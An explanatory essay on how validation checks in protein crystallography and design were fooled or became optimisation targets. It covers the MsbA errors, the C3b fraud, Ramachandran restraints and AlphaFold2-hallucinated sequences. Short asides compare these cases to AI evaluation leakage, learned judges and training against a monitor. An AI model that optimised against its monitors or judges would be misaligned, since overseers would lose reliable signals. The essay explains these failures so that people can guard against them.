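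Fabiola and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a test on rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold. They gradually gave the diffraction data more weight and the restraints less, which should eventually make free R rise. With test reflections chosen at random, free R kept falling even when the typical error in bond length reached 0.8 Å. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so the model no longer made chemical sense. Free R also kept falling when they chose test reflections in thin shells without margins. When they added margins, free R reached a minimum at a sensible weight, where the typical bond error was about 0.003 Å.

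The widest margins in this test left only 24% of the reflections for refinement. Much narrower margins left 90% and still gave a usable weight, so a crystallographer can remove enough of the bias to see overfitting without giving up most of the data. Jeffrey thinks it is hard to say how much the random choice lowered free R for MsbA.

### Discarding weak reflections

In one of the MsbA refinements and both EmrE refinements, the group also discarded reflections whose amplitudes were less than twice their estimated error, which improved its statistics. These reflections are hard to measure precisely, but they are still informative, because a weak reflection means that the waves from different atoms nearly cancel.

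Leaving out weak reflections lowers R almost automatically. In the small example from the first section, with measured amplitudes of 100, 50 and 20 and calculated ones of 90, 55 and 25, R is 20/170, or about 0.12. Without the weakest reflection, R is 15/150, or 0.10, even though the model has not changed. The test set loses its weak reflections too, so free R falls in the same way.

Jeffrey illustrates the size of the effect with the corrected MsbA structures, for which Chang's group reported figures with and without the weak reflections. For *E. coli* MsbA, discarding them cut the completeness of the data from 97% to 65%, R from 0.28 to 0.24, and free R from 0.31 to 0.28.

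The corrected structures also allow a direct comparison with the wrong ones:

| Protein | Wrong model: resolution | R | Free R | Corrected model: resolution | R | Free R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 4.5 Å | 0.27 | 0.38 | 5.3 Å | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| MsbA, *Salmonella* | 4.2 Å | 0.28 | 0.33 | 4.2 Å | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 3.7 Å | 0.28 | 0.35 | 4.0 Å | 0.33 | 0.36 |
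| EmrE alone | 3.8 Å | 0.32 | 0.35 | 4.2 Å | 0.34 | 0.36 |

In three of the four pairs, the wrong model has the better free R. The comparison is not entirely fair, because discarding data improved the figures for the wrong EmrE models but not the corrected figures in the table. But even after its weak reflections are discarded, the corrected *Salmonella* model has a free R of 0.35, against 0.33 for the wrong one at the same resolution, so a referee choosing between them by free R would have chosen the wrong structure.

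The gap between R and free R was a better guide here. It was 0.05 for the wrong *Salmonella* model and 0.02 for the corrected one. For *E. coli*, it was 0.11 for the wrong model and 0.03 for the corrected one. But for EmrE alone, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.02, too close to be useful.

### A structure from another laboratory

Besides free R, the MsbA models could be checked against HisP, a protein whose structure was already known. The section of MsbA that breaks down ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, resembles the same section of HisP. This comparison counted against the wrong model of *E. coli* MsbA but not the wrong model of *Salmonella* MsbA. For *E. coli* MsbA, Jeffrey could align 90 amino acids of the correct model with HisP, but only 44 of the wrong one. For *Salmonella* MsbA, the wrong model matched slightly better than the correct one, with 195 amino acids aligned to within 1.3 Å on average,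 compared with 176 to within 1.5 Å for the correct model.

Jeffrey suggests that the comparison may be biased, because the two proteins were known to be similar before anyone built a model of MsbA. If the builders used HisP as a guide, it helped produce the model, and by Kleywegt and Jones's definition it could no longer serve as a strong criterion.

The group's five papers didn't expose the error either, even though each new structure had its own experimental phases, which gave the group a fresh chance to notice that the earlier chain did not fit. Jeffrey thinks the earlier structures influenced how the group read the later maps. He also finds it notable that the group did not use its existing models to phase the later crystals, the usual shortcut when a similar structure is available.

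A structure from another laboratory exposed the error. In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of Sav1866, a bacterial transporter related to MsbA but with a different fold. As in the RuBisCO dispute, one of the structures had to be wrong. Chang's group then traced its error to the conversion program. A separate comparison by Christopher Tate raised the doubts about EmrE.

Sav1866 was a strong check on MsbA because nobody had used it in building MsbA and its map did not depend on Chang's program. But it came five years later and took a great deal of work. An easier test, available from the beginning, was to look closely at how well the group's models fitted the experimental map. Jeffrey says the group neglected to do this, and that getting free R into a publishable range seems to have mattered more.

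### C3b

C3b is part of the complement system, which helps the body destroy microbes. In 2006 *Nature* published three structures of it back to back, each from a different laboratory. Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*, recount that comparing them showed one to be an outlier, with some physically unlikely features. It came from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and its senior author was H.M. Krishna Murthy. Two domains that are important for C3b's function had a different shape or position from those in the other structures.

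Different shapes are not proof of an error, since a flexible protein can crystallize in more than one form. A group of crystallographers that included an author of one of the rival structures therefore downloaded the Alabama group's model and diffraction data. Two refinement programs reproduced the published statistics, and the model, the data and the paper all agreed with one another. The problems appeared only when the critics compared them with what they knew about real crystals:

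- The data had no sign of the liquid that surrounds the molecules in every protein crystal. This liquid weakens the reflections at the lowest resolution, so a model without it should fit those reflections very badly, with an R above 0.5. The C3b model without liquid fitted them well, as though the molecules had been in a vacuum.
- The molecules formed layers with empty gaps of 30 to 40 Å between them. A crystal needs contacts between its molecules in every direction, and nothing appeared to hold these layers together. The critics searched the gap for a protein that the authors might have missed and found none.
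- The B factors, which describe how far each atom is smeared out, were nearly the same throughout the molecule. Atoms exposed to liquid usually move more than buried ones. Even an unfolded domain with nothing to support it appeared in sharp detail.

The gap between R and free R was also unusually small for a structure at this resolution, which by itself would normally count in the structure's favour.

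Murthy and his co-authors replied that fragments of another protein, probably a contaminant, filled the gap between the layers. They had searched for these fragments with a standard program, which scored them at about 4 to 5. By the usual rule of thumb, a score below 5 means the program has found nothing, and C3b itself scored 92 in the same search. They also named three other structures in the archive with similar R and free R. Their figures were indeed not unique, which is one reason the figures could not show whether the structure was correct.

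The university published the results of its investigation in 2009. It found Murthy solely responsible for fraudulent data and identified nine papers for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016). *Nature* did not retract the C3b paper until 2016. Two years later the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, concluded that Murthy had "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" falsified or fabricated data for 11 protein structures, which he reported in nine papers and 12 archive entries. For six of the structures, including C3b, the finding covered the diffraction data as well as the atomic models. The government barred him from federal funding for ten years from April 2018.

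Murthy maintained that he had made honest mistakes of a kind other researchers also make. The judge rejected this in the Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018) and held that the only possible explanations were fraud or reckless indifference to the truth. Part of the evidence concerned overlapping atoms in the models. Two atoms cannot occupy the same place, so a real crystal would have no electron density to match such an error. But in several of these structures, including C3b, the deposited diffraction data agreed with the overlaps. This is hard to explain unless the data came from the model.

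### Why reserving data did not help

If somebody calculates diffraction data from a model, the reflections reserved as a test set come from that model too, so free R can be low without any tampering with the test set. Suppose a forger calculates every amplitude and adds random errors with a standard deviation of 25%. The average size of an error is then about 20%, so the model's R is about 0.20 on any large random sample of the reflections, including the test set. The forger can also refine the model against the working set, which lowers R a little, raises free R a little and produces an ordinary-looking gap between them.

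Rupp (2012), in *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, examined another structure of this kind, a birch pollen allergen at 2.8 Å. The entry had an R of 0.273 and a free R of 0.298, both unremarkable at that resolution. When he refined the deposited model further against the deposited data, the values fell to 0.019 and 0.040. For a nearly identical protein with good data at 2 Å, refinement gave 0.159 and 0.213.

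No model can fit real data as closely as 0.019, because real crystals contain liquid and disorder that no model describes exactly, and the measurements have errors. Rupp concluded that the deposited amplitudes were calculated rather than measured. He also chose a new, larger test set and got practically the same result. By the usual reading of free R, the refined model was one of the best protein structures ever made, but it fit so well because its data had come from a simple model.

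The MsbA test set had a different defect. Because of the repeated molecules, refinement against the working set also improved the fit to the test set. The test reflections were real measurements, and the sign error did not corrupt them, since refinement normally uses the average of the two partners that the program had swapped. A better division of the reflections would have reduced the leakage between the sets, but no division would have helped with C3b, because both of its sets had the same source. Detecting that problem required information from outside the source, such as the behaviour of liquid in crystals or the structures from the other two laboratories.

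AI developers can run into both problems. Suppose a developer has 100 questions, each worded ten ways, and reserves 10% of the 1,000 prompts at random. Nearly every reserved prompt will have other wordings of the same question in the training set, so a policy that has memorized the answers will do well on it. The developer can fix this by reserving whole questions, much as crystallographers reserve whole shells. But if the same learned judge scores both sets, then even when everyone acts honestly, no way of dividing the prompts will reveal the judge's errors, as with the invented citations in the first section.

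A small difference between training and reserved scores can therefore mean that the model has learned something real, that information has leaked between the sets, or that both sets contain the same error. A developer can test for leakage by dividing the data more cleanly and checking whether the reserved score drops, as it did for the virus structures. If it doesn't drop, both sets may still contain the same error.

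### New rules for depositors

Critics could examine the C3b data because Murthy's group had deposited them, although the archive did not yet require it. Some of the MsbA and EmrE entries gave the position of only one atom per amino acid, which made them much harder to test. According to *The data universe of structural biology*, the International Union of Crystallography recommended compulsory deposition of diffraction data in 2000 and enforced it in its own journals. The archive did not require it until February 2008, a change that Kleywegt and colleagues attribute directly to the C3b case. In 2010 the archive extended the rule to data from nuclear magnetic resonance, another way of determining structures.

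The rule lets other people run tests that the depositor did not choose. An *Editorial* in one of the Union's journals says that a separate fraud would have been hard to discover without the deposited data files.

The archive's managers also convened a group of specialists, who met near Cambridge in April 2008 to recommend better tests. Their report, *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011), proposed comparing each new structure with the more than 70,000 already in the archive. One recommended test measures how tightly the atoms pack together, and structures that were probably fabricated stood out clearly on it. Others check the diffraction data for unlikely patterns or for symmetry that the crystallographer missed. Missed symmetry lowers free R for the same reason that repeated molecules do, and an analysis cited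 in the report suggested that about 2% of entries might be affected.

These tests could pick out the structures in the Murthy case, but the specialists already knew about those structures when they chose the tests, which weakens the evidence. A future forger would also know about the tests and could add the effect of liquid to the calculated data or choose a model without gaps.

Read and colleagues also wanted journal editors and referees to see a summary of the results before publication. The archive has produced such reports for new X-ray structures since 2013. *The RCSB protein data bank* records that it has produced them for all entries since May 2016. The Departmental Appeals Board decision shows why outside readers are needed. Archive staff had noticed overlapping atoms in some of Murthy's deposits and invited him to correct them. He deposited the models unchanged, and the archive accepted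 them. A referee with the same information could have asked for an explanation before the paper appeared. The archive's managers have since urged journals to require the report with every manuscript, according to RCSB PDB.

The mandatory files still contain amplitudes calculated from the detector images, not the images themselves. The critics of the C3b structure wrote in 2007 that only the original images could settle whether it was genuine, and Rupp repeated the recommendation to preserve them. Images are much harder to invent than amplitudes, because convincing ones must also reproduce the background scattering, the detector's flaws and the gradual damage X-rays do to the crystal.

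## The Ramachandran plot: a check that became a target

Free R compares a model with measurements from the same data set that produced the model, so it could not expose the C3b fraud. The Ramachandran plot relies on outside knowledge of which shapes a protein chain can take without its atoms colliding. For years it was a strong criterion in Kleywegt and Jones's sense, because refinement programs ignored the angles it displays. That changed when researchers with blurred maps needed extra restraints and began taking them from the plot.

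### Two angles for every amino acid

Each amino acid adds three atoms to the backbone of a protein: a nitrogen, a central carbon called Cα, which carries the side chain, and another carbon, which carries an oxygen. The bond between one amino acid and the next hardly rotates, so the atoms around it form a flat group, the peptide plane. The bonds on either side of Cα do rotate, and the angles φ (phi) and ψ (psi) describe their rotation, φ for the bond to the nitrogen and ψ for the bond to the other carbon. Given standard bond lengths and angles, the φ and ψ values for every amino acid determine the course of the backbone almost completely.

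Atoms take up space, so they collide at many combinations of φ and ψ. If both angles are 0°, for example, the oxygen of the preceding amino acid runs into the nitrogen and hydrogen of the following one. In 1963 G. N. Ramachandran, C. Ramakrishnan and V. Sasisekharan published a plot of ψ against φ that marked the combinations free of collisions. According to the American Peptide Society's *The Ramachandran Plot*, the vast majority of combinations are forbidden, and the allowed regions correspond to the regular structures in proteins. Helices cluster around a φ of −60° and a ψ of −45°, and the strands of sheets around −120° and 130°. Glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, can reach many combinations that other amino acids cannot.

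A crystallographer can twist a chain into an impossible shape without stretching a bond. If a refinement program restrains only bond lengths, bond angles and flat groups, the data and the builder mostly determine φ and ψ. Programs also push colliding atoms apart, but only weakly. A builder who has traced the chain wrongly has to force it through density that belongs to other atoms, which puts many amino acids in forbidden regions.

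Morris, MacArthur and colleagues (1992) found that the angles cluster more tightly as resolution improves. But the angles in some structures clustered tightly at fairly low resolution, and those in others scattered abnormally despite high-resolution data. Crystallographers could therefore use the plot to learn more about a model than they knew from its resolution.

### Counting outliers and collisions

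PROCHECK (1993) was the first widely used program to check protein structures against the plot. Its developers needed about 100,000 pairs of angles to mark out the normal regions, and according to Read and colleagues, they could get that many only by using every entry in the archive. The reference data therefore included poor models, with the kind of errors the program was supposed to detect.

Over the next decade the archive grew enough for developers to be selective. WHAT_CHECK added separate distributions for helices, strands and other stretches, and a procedure for updating them every year. MolProbity, from Duke University, drew on 100,000 amino acids from good structures, enough to define the limits of rare combinations as well as common ones. Its favoured regions contain 98% of the good data, and the goal is for less than 0.05% of a model's amino acids to be outliers. A sound model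 of 300 amino acids should therefore have about six outside the favoured regions and usually no outliers.

MolProbity also checks the contacts between all atoms, including hydrogens. Chen, Arendall and colleagues (2009) present the program in *MolProbity* as a way to diagnose most local errors in a crystal structure and guide their correction. Hydrogen barely scatters X-rays, so builders often leave it out. But hydrogens are half the atoms in a protein and take part in most of the contacts, according to *Refinement and Validation* (Afonine, 2025), a lecture by one of the developers of *Phenix*. MolProbity adds the hydrogens and looks for pairs of atoms that overlap by more than 0.4 Å but aren't bonded to each other. The clashscore is the number of these overlaps per 1,000 atoms, and Afonine expects a good model to score below 10. With hydrogens, the 20-kilodalton protein from the earlier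 sections has about 3,000 atoms, so a clashscore of 10 would mean 30 overlaps.

Hydrogens can reveal errors that the density map does not. The side chain of asparagine ends in a nitrogen and an oxygen, which scatter X-rays almost identically, so a builder can easily put the side chain in the wrong way round with hardly any change in the fit to the data. But the nitrogen carries two hydrogens and the oxygen none, and in the wrong orientation the hydrogens often clash with neighbouring atoms.

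Clashes also tend to cluster around larger mistakes. In one example from *Seeing the PDB*, clashes and odd side-chain angles appeared together at the start of a helix. The builder had swapped an aspartate's backbone and side chain, so each sat in the other's density. When researchers switched them back, the outliers disappeared and the map had room for another turn of the helix. Nobody had adjusted the model just to remove the clashes, and the extra turn was separate evidence that the correction was right.

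### Restraining the angles

By the late 2010s, many new structures came from electron cryo-microscopy (cryo-EM), which combines images of many frozen molecules into a density map. Most of these structures had resolutions between 3 and 5 Å, where the bumps that mark the backbone oxygens largely disappear. Afonine shows a perfect helix losing its shape when a program refines it into a low-resolution map with only the standard restraints. The plot was an obvious source of further information, and several programs, including *Phenix* and the model-building program Coot, let users restrain φ and ψ directly. A typical restraint adds a penalty for each amino acid,

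E = w(φ − φtarget)² + w(ψ − ψtarget)²

where w sets the strength and the two targets mark a point in a normal region of the plot.

Sobolev, Afonine and colleagues (2020) explain in *A global Ramachandran score identifies protein structures with unlikely stereochemistry* that the refinement program picks targets near the model's current angles, so a wrong model gets wrong targets. They cite earlier work that found wrongly fitted peptide planes in more than half of all atomic models. To correct an upside-down plane, someone has to turn it over, which moves two amino acids to distant parts of the plot. Refinement cannot do this because it makes only small changes. With the Ramachandran restraint on, it instead moves the two amino acids to the nearest acceptable place, so the program reports no outliers even though the plane is still upside down.

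A 6.7 Å cryo-EM structure (archive code 6f38) shows this on a large scale. Its amino acids lie along the borders of the helix and strand regions, with none between the regions. Sobolev and colleagues think the starting model probably had many outliers, which strong restraints then pulled to the edge of the nearest region.

Afonine describes a general trend in which validation metrics gradually become refinement goals, so validation catches fewer problems. Developers have also added restraints on side-chain angles and on the Cβ deviation, which measures how far the first atom of a side chain lies from its ideal position. The Cβ deviation can fail as a check even without a restraint of its own. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* warns that at low resolution, the ordinary restraints on bonds and angles may have to be so tight that they hold the atom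 in its ideal position relative to the backbone, even if the whole group is in the wrong place.

The plot can influence a model even without a penalty term. PDB_REDO, an automated system that refines and rebuilds crystal structures from the archive, flips a peptide plane only if this improves the fit to the map and the new angles are at least as good on the Ramachandran plot as the old ones (Joosten, Joosten and colleagues, 2012, *PDB_REDO*). The rule is sensible because the map still has to support the change, but it means the plot helps to select the model.

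Researchers can also move outliers by hand. *Molecular and Immunological Properties of a Chimeric Glycosyl Hydrolase 18* describes a candidate vaccine against the parasite *Leishmania*. The computer-predicted protein had three outliers among its 432 amino acids, so the designers moved them into allowed regions and then reported zero outliers. They had no density map to show where the three belonged, so reaching zero is hardly evidence that the model improved.

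### Scoring the whole distribution

An outlier count depends only on which side of a boundary each amino acid falls on. It doesn't measure how the amino acids are spread out within the boundary, and the restraints distort that spread. Hooft, Sander and Vriend proposed a measure of the spread in 1997, and WHAT_CHECK reported it, but the measure never became routine in validation. Sobolev and colleagues revived it as the Ramachandran Z-score, or Rama-Z.

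The program divides the plot into small squares, 4° on a side, and counts how many amino acids from high-quality structures fall in each. Sobolev and colleagues used about 1.6 million amino acids. They made 64 separate plots, because the normal distribution depends on the type of amino acid and on whether it is in a helix, a strand or a loop. Dialpuri, Bagdonas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and validation of overall N-glycan conformation in Privateer*, who adapted the method to sugars, explain how to score a single pair of angles:

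z = (c − c̄) / s

Here c is the count in the square where the pair falls, c̄ is the average count over all squares of that plot, and s is the standard deviation of the counts. The program averages z over the protein and rescales the result:

Rama-Z = (z̄ − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of z̄ among the reference structures. Good structures therefore have an average Rama-Z of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

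Suppose the squares of one plot have an average count of 10 and a standard deviation of 40. An amino acid on the main peak, where the count is 400, has a z of 9.75. One near the edge of the favoured region, where the count is 30, has a z of 0.5, and an outlier in an empty square has a z of −0.25. Moving the outlier to near that edge removes it from the outlier list but raises its z by only 0.75, so a model with many such corrections still has a low average z. If restraints pull every amino acid onto the peak, the average z is too high, because real proteins have some spread.

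Rama-Z scores that are too high are therefore also suspicious. Sobolev and colleagues treat an absolute value of up to 2 as normal, between 2 and 3 as unlikely but possible, and above 3 as improbable. The original cutoff was more lenient, at −4. No model with a resolution better than 1.2 Å scored below −3, but 14% of those between 1.2 and 5 Å did.

The four models below, three from Sobolev and colleagues and one (6KS6) from Afonine, all have respectable counts or nearly so:

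| Archive code | Resolution | In favoured regions | Outliers | Rama-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1rje | 2 Å | 95.3% | 0.3% | −5.4 |
| 6KS6 | 3.0 Å | 96.4% | 0.2% | −4.1 |
| 5jLh | 3.9 Å | 93.3% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| 6g2t | 9 Å | 97.6% | 0.4% | 2.5 |

The first model has a free R of 0.21, so it passes that test too, but on the plot its helices sit visibly to one side of where helices belong. Researchers produced the last model, 6g2t, by refining the one before it, 5jLh, against a much blurrier map, using restraints on hydrogen bonds and then on the plot. 6g2t has better counts than 5jLh despite the worse data, but its points also fall into a grid of horizontal and vertical lines that 5jLh doesn't have.

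Two models of the same protein illustrate the point about high scores more directly, because one comes from much better data. An X-ray structure at 1.5 Å has a Rama-Z of −0.8. A cryo-EM model at 3.2 Å, built with tight Ramachandran restraints throughout, has a Rama-Z of 2.4. Nearly all the cryo-EM model's amino acids sit on the peaks of the plot, but its clashscore is 131.

Rama-Z is imprecise for small proteins. Sobolev and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by recalculating the score with one pair of angles left out at a time. The uncertainty averages 0.73 for models of 100 amino acids and 0.24 for models of 1,000. Good regions can also hide bad ones in the overall score. One 3.6 Å model scored −2.3 overall, but its helices scored −4.0 and its strands −4.2, while the loops, which made up 65% of the model, scored 0.2.

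Rama-Z doesn't add any new evidence either, since it uses the same two angles as the restraints. It catches restrained models because the usual restraints pull on each amino acid separately and do not reproduce the natural spread of angles. If a program steered Rama-Z itself towards zero, a wrong model could get a normal value.

CaBLAM, a newer part of MolProbity, measures the backbone over a longer stretch. *Cryo-EM model validation recommendations based on outcomes of the 2019 EMDataResource challenge* explains how it works. CaBLAM computes two torsion angles from the Cα atoms of five successive amino acids, as though these atoms were bonded to each other. A third angle compares the directions of the backbone oxygens on either side of the middle amino acid. The program looks up how common this combination of three angles is in high-quality models.

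CaBLAM suits low resolution, where a builder can often follow the chain from one Cα to the next but cannot see which way the oxygens point. If the chain's path is normal but the oxygens point in directions rarely seen with such a path, a peptide plane is probably the wrong way round, even if φ and ψ are within bounds. Restraints on single amino acids do not directly target this combination. But φ and ψ largely determine the CaBLAM angles, so CaBLAM is only partly independent of the Ramachandran plot, and restraining the CaBLAM angles would remove much of that independence.

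### The case for restraints

Leaving the angles unrestrained when data are weak means ignoring useful knowledge of how φ and ψ are usually distributed in real proteins. Sobolev and colleagues recommend using all such knowledge at low resolution. Richardson and colleagues advise builders to make a structure much more regular than it looks in a blurred map. They say this almost always turns out to be right when somebody later solves the structure at higher resolution.

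Crystallographers already accept this trade-off for bond lengths, which programs nearly always restrain and papers still report. When the backbone angles are restrained too, the Ramachandran plot can still show that a model was built competently, but it is poor evidence that the chain is correct. Similarly, an AI developer who penalizes a policy for what a monitor flags can learn less from that monitor afterwards.

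Afonine advises using Ramachandran restraints to prevent outliers, never to remove them. If a peptide plane is already the right way up, the restraint targets the right region and keeps a blurred map from pulling the plane away. If the plane is upside down, the builder should turn it over before applying the restraint. In one 3.8 Å model, extensive rebuilding and refinement by hand greatly improved Rama-Z, from −4.3 to −2.5, though that is still outside the normal range.

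The extra information can also come from somewhere other than the plot. Afonine and colleagues have developed AQuaRef, which replaces the usual restraints with energies from a machine-learning model that approximates quantum-mechanical calculations. The model was trained on calculations for short peptides, not on how often each pair of angles occurs in the archive. In tests on 41 cryo-EM and 30 X-ray structures, AQuaRef gave better geometry than standard methods, with an equal or better fit to the data. A good Ramachandran plot from this kind of refinement is stronger evidence than one from a program that restrained the plot itself.

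Strong restraints can also remove real outliers. Afonine gives the example of structure 3NOQ, where the data support an isoleucine outlier. Unusual angles often matter for how a protein holds together or does its job, according to *Atomic model validation using the CCP-EM software suite*. Sobolev and colleagues therefore prefer "no unexplained" outliers to no outliers as a standard. Joosten and colleagues expect most outliers to be either interesting or wrong, and caution that a model without outliers is not necessarily optimal.

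### A protein whose true structure is known

With a real protein, it is hard to tell how far a good score can mislead, because nobody knows the exact structure. James Holton, who works at an X-ray beamline of the Advanced Light Source in California, therefore set up the UNTANGLE Challenge with simulated data. *The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* (Hopkins, Terwilliger and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The true structure comes from a scorpion toxin of 64 amino acids and has two slightly different shapes, A and B, each present in half of the molecules. The team calculated diffraction data from this structure at about 1 Å resolution and added realistic measurement noise.

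The map shows two positions for an atom, but not how these pair with the positions of the neighbouring atom. If a builder pairs them wrongly, a bond has to stretch between positions that belong to different shapes of the molecule. Refinement cannot repair this, because the two positions would have to pass through each other, and midway the model would fit the map badly. In one starting model, the team swapped the two positions of a single atom and refined again. One bond ended up 11 standard deviations too long, but free R rose only from 3.1% to 3.4%.

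Holton (2025), in *Progress on the UNTANGLE Challenge for revealing cooperative motions*, hopes to use geometry to work out the pairing, and with it how the parts of a protein move together. The challenge therefore has its own geometry score, on which lower is better. The score starts with the squared deviation

E = [(v − v₀) / σ]²

for every bond length, angle and similar quantity, where v is the value in the model, v₀ the ideal and σ the normal spread. In each of 11 categories, which include clashes and the Ramachandran plot, it adds the average E and the worst E, and gives each little weight if it could easily be noise. Above 10, E rises only with its logarithm. Slides from the Advanced Light Source (2025) explain the reason: reducing a deviation from 10.1σ to 10σ should not count as much as reducing one from 3.3σ to 3σ, though the squares change by about the same amount. The limit also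 makes room for real outliers, and the true structure has a few, including an unusual side-chain angle in a glutamate.

Hopkins and colleagues compared many models on this score and on free R:

| Model | Geometry score | Free R |
|---|---|---|
| True structure, after refinement | 18.2 | 3.14% |
| Model with many wrong pairings | 80.5 | 4.75% |
| Automatically built model | 18.1 | 18.4% |

The second model has 129 atoms with their two positions exchanged. Its free R of 4.75% is worse than the true structure's, but it would look superb to anyone who did not know the answer, since the typical protein at 1.5 Å has 21%. The problem shows up in the geometry score, because the model has six clashes and bonds that are six standard deviations off. (Elsewhere the paper gives this model a geometry score of 104 and a free R of 4.4%, which lead to the same conclusion.)

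The automatically built model has the opposite problem. The program built one shape where there are two, so it had no pairings to get wrong, and its geometry score is marginally better than the true structure's. Only its free R of 18.4% shows that it is wrong. That value is clearly bad in the simulation, where the true structure gets 3.14%, but it might not have raised suspicion on real data, because the published model of the actual toxin has an R of 16.3%.

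Each number misses one of the bad models because refinement balances two aims. It minimizes

T = Tdata + w × Trestraints

and if the model is wrong in a way that refinement cannot repair, the two terms conflict. A large w then keeps the geometry neat at the expense of the data, and a small w does the reverse. Hopkins and colleagues give an extreme example with AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. After they adjusted its best single prediction for geometry alone, the score was 7.97, far better than the truth, but free R was 56%, close to what randomly placed atoms would give.

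The geometry score soon became a target too. Tom Terwilliger wrote a program for *Phenix* that tries many pairings, keeps those with low geometry scores, and then varies the weight w to lower the score further. One of the resulting models had a lower geometry score than the true structure, 17.6 to 18.2, with a free R of 3.71%. But a map of the differences between model and data showed that something was wrong. The extra weight on geometry had hidden strain in the model. When the team refined such a model again with the settings used for the true structure, its geometry score rose to 58.4 and its free R fell to 3.4%.

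Checking both the geometry score and free R catches both bad models in the table, but this is less reliable once a program has searched for models that do well on both. Starting from a model built by hand, Terwilliger's program reached a geometry score of 19.7 and a free R of 3.3%, both close to the true structure's values. But only 47% of the pairings matched the true structure, about what random labels would give. However, a long stretch with all its labels swapped can count as a mismatch even if it is correct internally.

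The hardest level of the challenge asks for a model that is truly different from the correct one and scores at least as well on free R and geometry. Holton's team included it to test whether the true structure is the only one that scores that well. Hopkins and colleagues report that Spencer Passmore has claimed a solution, with a full account still to come. If the solution holds up, even perfect scores on both measures would not be enough to identify the true structure.

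## Protein designs and docking poses scored by neural networks

In the UNTANGLE Challenge, a program could improve a model's geometry score, but the model still had to fit the diffraction data. Protein designers have no such data for a new protein, because it does not exist yet. Many instead search for amino acid sequences that a neural network predicts, with high confidence, will fold into a definite shape. The network acts as a learned judge, with its confidence as the score, and the first real measurement comes when a laboratory makes the protein.

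### Sequences optimized against AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 gives two measures of confidence with each structure it predicts. One, pLDDT, estimates how accurately it has placed each amino acid, and the other, pTM, estimates how close the overall shape is to the true one. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used both to design proteins in which several identical chains form a ring. Designers call this kind of search hallucination. In its standard form it works as follows:

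1. The program starts with a random sequence and gives AlphaFold2 as many copies of it as the ring should have.
2. It combines pLDDT, pTM and the evenness of the spacing between the predicted chains into one number, L, for which lower is better.
3. It makes a small change to the sequence and computes L again.
4. If L has fallen, it keeps the change. If L has risen, it keeps the change with probability exp[−(Lnew − Lold)/T], where a larger T makes the search more willing to accept a temporary loss.

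A successful search usually took a few hundred steps. Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with pLDDT and pTM both above 0.7 and produced them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the intended number of chains and the intended mix of helices and strands.

The team suspected that the search had overfitted and produced adversarial sequences, which get confident predictions but have unrealistic physical properties. This is plausible because AlphaFold2 was trained on structures of proteins that researchers had managed to produce and study, so it had little opportunity to learn which sequences clump together or never fold.

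Wicky and colleagues then kept the predicted backbones, discarded the sequences, and used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone. They used AlphaFold2 to predict whether each new sequence would fold into its intended backbone. This time 71 of the 96 proteins tested were produced at high levels, and the median yield was 247 mg per litre of culture, compared with 9 mg for the original sequences. At least 21 had the right number of chains. The team tried to crystallize 19 and solved the structures of seven, which differed from the designs by a median of only 0.6 Å.

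AlphaFold2 had given both groups high scores, so its confidence could not have distinguished them. The groups differed in how heavily the designers had optimized against that confidence. The original sequences came from hundreds of steps, each guided by AlphaFold2's score, whereas in the second round the designers used AlphaFold2 only to select from a few dozen sequences generated by another network. The second group also had to meet slightly stricter thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The crystal structures also show that the original search had found workable backbones and that the problem was in the sequences.

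The team could have spotted the problem with a second structure predictor. When Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through an updated version of RoseTTAFold, it confidently predicted the structures of almost all the ProteinMPNN sequences but failed to do so for most of the originals. RoseTTAFold was a useful reference judge here, although nobody had used it to guide the search for sequences.

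### Filtering with a second predictor

Since then, much of the work has focused on binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that generally fewer than 1% of designs made with the older physics-based methods worked. Designers first used AlphaFold2 to filter finished designs. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reanalysed designs from a physics-based method and concluded that filtering them with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold could raise the success rate considerably. The designers had not optimized those proteins against either network, so a high score was better evidence than it had been for the 150 ring proteins.

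*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes how BindCraft uses AlphaFold2 both to make designs and to filter them. BindCraft first uses the multimer version of AlphaFold2, which predicts how several chains fit together, to search for a binder. ProteinMPNN or a variant of it then rewrites the sequence everywhere except where the binder touches its target. Finally, the monomer version of AlphaFold2, which was not trained on complexes, has to reproduce the result. *Ovo* calls this last step an "orthogonal check", the term that Kleywegt and Jones used for a strong criterion.

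The monomer version is only partly independent in their sense. It cannot have learned mistakes from complexes, but both versions have similar architectures and learned from the same archive how single chains fold. Even so, *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports experimental success rates of 10% to 100% for BindCraft's designs. These rates are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the monomer check contributed.

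Such methods are easy to overestimate without laboratory tests. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which introduces a competing method called Genie 3, mentions a hypothesis that search-based methods do well partly because they use the same predictor as both the objective and the filter. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProtDBench*, extend this concern to different predictors from the same family. A search might find sequences that all these predictors rate highly but that have no biological meaning.

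Liu and colleagues also tested predictors as filters on physics-based designs that a laboratory had already sorted into binders and non-binders. When each predictor kept its top-scoring 1%, the predictors found largely different binders, and few binders were in every predictor's top 1%, so predictors trained on similar structures are not interchangeable. But a designer who optimizes sequences against one predictor needs to know whether another makes the same mistakes on them. This test can't show that, because nobody had optimized the physics-based designs against a predictor. Liu and colleagues leave a systematic comparison to future work.

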